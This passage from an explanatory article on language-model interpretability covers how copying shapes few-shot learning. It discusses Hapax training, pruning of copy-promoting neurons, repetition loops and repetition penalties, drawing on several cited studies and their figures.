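The two versions differ because some tasks have very few possible answers. If a model has to label a review "positive" or "negative", the right label is usually in the five examples, so copying one of their labels at random will often give the right answer. The normal model got 64.6% of such reviews right on standard prompts but only 2.7% when the right label was missing from the examples. The Hapax model improved from 17.4% to 36.8%.

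Standard prompts favor a model that copies answers from the examples, and the second version favors one that avoids them, as Hapax trains it to do, so neither version is quite fair. The best comparison comes from tasks where the answer would hardly ever appear in the examples anyway, so scores barely change between versions. The Hapax model was clearly better at putting verbs into the past tense (78.2% against 55.3%) and forming plurals (76.6% against 63.9%). It was worse at capitalizing whole words (59.0% against 78.2%), perhaps because that task mostly involves repeating the word.

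Both models also began to solve abstractive tasks at about the same time. In two additional training runs, until step 3,000 both kinds of model stayed below 3% accuracy on prompts that didn't contain the answer, and then both improved. Function-vector heads and concept induction heads formed with or without Hapax. This is good evidence that models don't need the usual burst of induction heads to learn these tasks. It fits Sabry and Belz's finding that extra copying exercises barely improved learning from examples. However, the Hapax model could still copy to some extent, so weaker copying might have helped. But the stricter version, which could hardly repeat random tokens, still named the right capital for 29.1% of countries, about as often as the normal model.

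The experiment also indicates that Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, tracks copying much more than the ability to learn a new task. In the Hapax model, this gap never made its usual jump and eventually turned negative, although the model was learning to solve new tasks from examples. When the researchers counted only tokens that copying can't predict, the normal model showed no jump either.

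### Is the gain in translation real?

On translation, the Hapax model averaged 6.1% accuracy and the normal model 4.3%. Both scores are low partly because only one English word counts as correct for each source word, and it is sometimes an odd choice. For example, the expected translation of the French "argile" is "mud", though the word usually means "clay". The Hapax model did significantly better than the normal model when translating from Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese and Japanese, but the differences for the other four languages were too small to be sure of.

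The stricter version translated best, at 7.9%, although its average over all 34 tasks was only 10.9% on standard prompts. Weakening copying would help translation if repeating the source word competes with translating it, as it did in Körner and colleagues' multilingual model. But the scores don't show how many wrong answers were copies, so the gain could have another cause. For instance, removing almost a third of the tokens from the loss makes the harder tokens count for more in each update, which may have helped. In line with this, the Hapax model was better than the normal model at predicting tokens that copying can't supply. The run that skipped tokens at random doesn't rule this explanation out, because it removed easy and hard tokens alike and stopped after 5,000 steps.

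### What the model loses

The Hapax model is much worse at predicting ordinary text. At step 5,000, its loss on held-out text was 3.76 nats, compared with 2.67 for the normal model and 2.70 for the model with random skipping. The normal model therefore typically gave the actual next token about three times as much probability as the Hapax model did.

The Hapax model also lost much of its ability to find an answer in the prompt. The normal model was significantly better on 23 of 28 such tasks, and the Hapax model on one. When asked for the first of three words, the normal model was right 94.9% of the time and the Hapax model 19.1%. Accuracy at picking out a person's name from a sentence fell from 72.0% to 19.9%. A model that can't reliably repeat a name from a document would have little practical use, so Hapax makes more sense as an experiment than as a way to train models.

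The main results come from one run of each kind. Two additional runs, on different hardware and at lower numerical precision, showed similar patterns, as did a pair of larger models with 2.8 billion parameters. When the examples didn't contain the answer, Hapax averaged 30.3% and normal training 18.4%. Even the larger models are small and had little training by current standards, and many of the tasks were too hard for them. Abilities that only appear in larger models might depend on copying in ways these tests can't detect.

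### Pruning neurons that copy answers

Researchers can weaken a model's copying without retraining it. Some have scaled copy-promoting weights and ablated induction heads, and others have worked on individual neurons, the intermediate numbers an MLP computes before its output.

Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, looked for neurons that make a model copy an answer from the solved examples. They used prompts that ask for the number of vowels in a word:

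```
New York → 2, Lyon → 1, Florida →
```

The right answer is 3. If the model answers 2 or 1, it has made a copying error. For prompts with such errors, the researchers measured the difference between the total probability of the examples' answers and the probability of the right answer. They then raised each neuron's weight from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up its effect on this difference. They deleted the neurons with the largest effects, removing between 1% and 10% of the neurons in one layer. They chose the layer and percentage that worked best for counting vowels, then tested the pruned model on 18 other tasks.

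| Task | Model | Examples in prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter of the alphabet | GPT-2 small | 2 | 17% | 55% |
| Capitalizing a letter | OPT-350M | 1 | 24% | 51% |
| Antonyms | GPT-2 small | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| Capital of a country | GPT-2 small | 2 | 22% | 22% |
| Last item in a list | GPT-2 medium | 2 | 78% | 75% |
| Smallest number in a list | OPT-350M | 4 | 44% | 41% |

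These rows include some of the largest gains. Most changes were smaller, and losses rarely exceeded three or four points. Deleting the same number of random neurons usually made little difference, so the gains are not a general effect of pruning.

Pruning harmed other abilities far less than Hapax did, probably because it targets a narrower kind of copying. Picking an item from a list also requires copying, but from the question rather than the examples, and pruning improved performance on these tasks much more often than it harmed it. Pruning helped little on factual tasks such as naming capitals, perhaps because the model seldom considered the right answer nearly as likely as the copied one. All these tasks have short answers, so they don't test whether pruning makes longer texts worse.

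### Copying that doesn't stop

In longer texts, copying can make a model repeat itself. Once the model has written the same phrase twice, its induction heads can promote a third copy, and each new copy gives them another one to continue. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia models the beginnings of 16,000 ordinary sentences and always took the most probable next token. The output fell into repetition 82% of the time. Weaker copying seems to help. Şahin and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate 100 continuations from each of their models. It rated 84% of the normal model's continuations as not fluent, while the Hapax model did much better. The examples show the normal model repeating itself early on.

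Induction may not be the only cause of these loops, however. Mahaut and Franzon compared loops that arose after ordinary text with loops they provoked by putting the same phrase in the prompt twice. Pythia-1.4B's output was identical in both cases, but after ordinary text the model was confident from the first repetition, and many heads each contributed a little. After a repeated phrase, it started out much less confident, and a few heads counteracted the loop, more strongly with each cycle. Two heads promoted the loop in both cases, but after ordinary text they became fully active only once the phrase had occurred twice. Some other process probably starts the loops after ordinary text, and ordinary copying then contributes. The researchers chose the ordinary prompts because they produced loops, which may explain some of the early confidence.

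The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly divides loops into two kinds. One depends on a circuit of attention heads and MLPs that copies repeated text. The other appears very early in training, when attention collapses onto tokens with little content, such as line breaks.

Repetitive training text also makes loops more likely, but it can't fully explain them. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, started models from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly took the most probable next token, letting the model see only the last two. Pythia-160M got stuck repeating a single token in 43% of cases, and GPT-Neo-125M in 5%, although both are transformers of similar size trained on the same text. With only two tokens visible, an induction head has almost nothing to copy, so this test is weak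 evidence about loops in longer texts.

### Repetition neurons

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active when a loop begins. They collected 1,000 looping texs from each of four models and compared every neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before and after the repetition began. The neurons with the largest increases were mostly in the last layer, with a smaller group in the middle layers.

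Switching off the repetition neurons at the start of a loop removed up to 25% of the loops, or 35% with the best settings, without much harm to the model's predictions. Adding 1 to their activity made normal texts repetitive. In one example, the model finished its sentence and then began to repeat text from before the intervention, which suggests that the neurons encourage copying in general and not just repetition of the latest word. Activating random neurons also caused many loops, so loops can also result from disturbing the model.

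The effect of switching off repetition neurons depends heavily on their position. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, switched off 250 of these neurons at a time in Llama-3.1-8B. They counted loops, tested whether the model could learn from ten examples to recognize patterns such as "XHXH", and tested its translation from Czech, German and Chinese into English.

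| Switched off | Loops | Patterns recognized | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition neurons in middle layers | Fewer | 2 to 7 points lower | −0.8 to +0.2 |
| Repetition neurons in late layers | Up to 40% fewer | 38 to 68 points lower | −12.0 to −3.6 |
| Top 3% of induction heads | Far fewer | 53 to 77 points lower | Not tested |

The model evidently needs the late neurons and the induction heads for other tasks, but it can do without the middle neurons fairly easily. The drops in pattern recognition somewhat overstate the loss of ability. Without these components, the model also became better at identifying sequences with no pattern, so part of the change is a general shift towards answering "no pattern".

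### Stopping loops in newer models

Most software for running language models offers a cruder remedy, a repetition penalty that lowers the score of every token already in the text. Like Liu, Wang and colleagues' correction for translation, the penalty acts from outside the model to suppress copying. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes the usual tradeoff, in which a strong penalty damages formatting and fluency and a weak one fails to stop the repetition loops.

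In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that one of Google's Gemma 4 models could no longer write a program in Rust properly with a high penalty of 1.30. It had already used the command "writeln!", so it invented "writable!", which doesn't exist. It also turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". A penalty of 1.15 did no such damage in their tests.

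The Gemma models often get stuck in loops when writing long lists. When one of them was asked to name the 88 constellations, the first 47 entries were mostly right, and the other 41 were all "Volans". Lazaridis and colleagues looked for small changes to the weights that would prevent this. Changing two neurons was enough in the smallest model and three in the next, while one of the larger models needed changes to 1,062. On new prompts and random seeds, the number of answers that looped fell from 46 to 12 out of 384 across the four models, with no detectable loss on general tests.

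The edits are less precise than they appear from these numbers. In one of the four models, they did not clearly work better than random edits of the same size, and the neurons that seemed most important varied from one looping answer to the next. A list that no longer loops can still be wrong or incomplete.

When the researchers allowed longer answers, the two larger models got stuck in a different way, correcting themselves for thousands of tokens about a fact they couldn't recall. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained to reason step by step often loop like this, repeating an argument instead of an exact phrase. Methods that target repeated words don't catch these loops, and weakening copying can't supply the missing fact.
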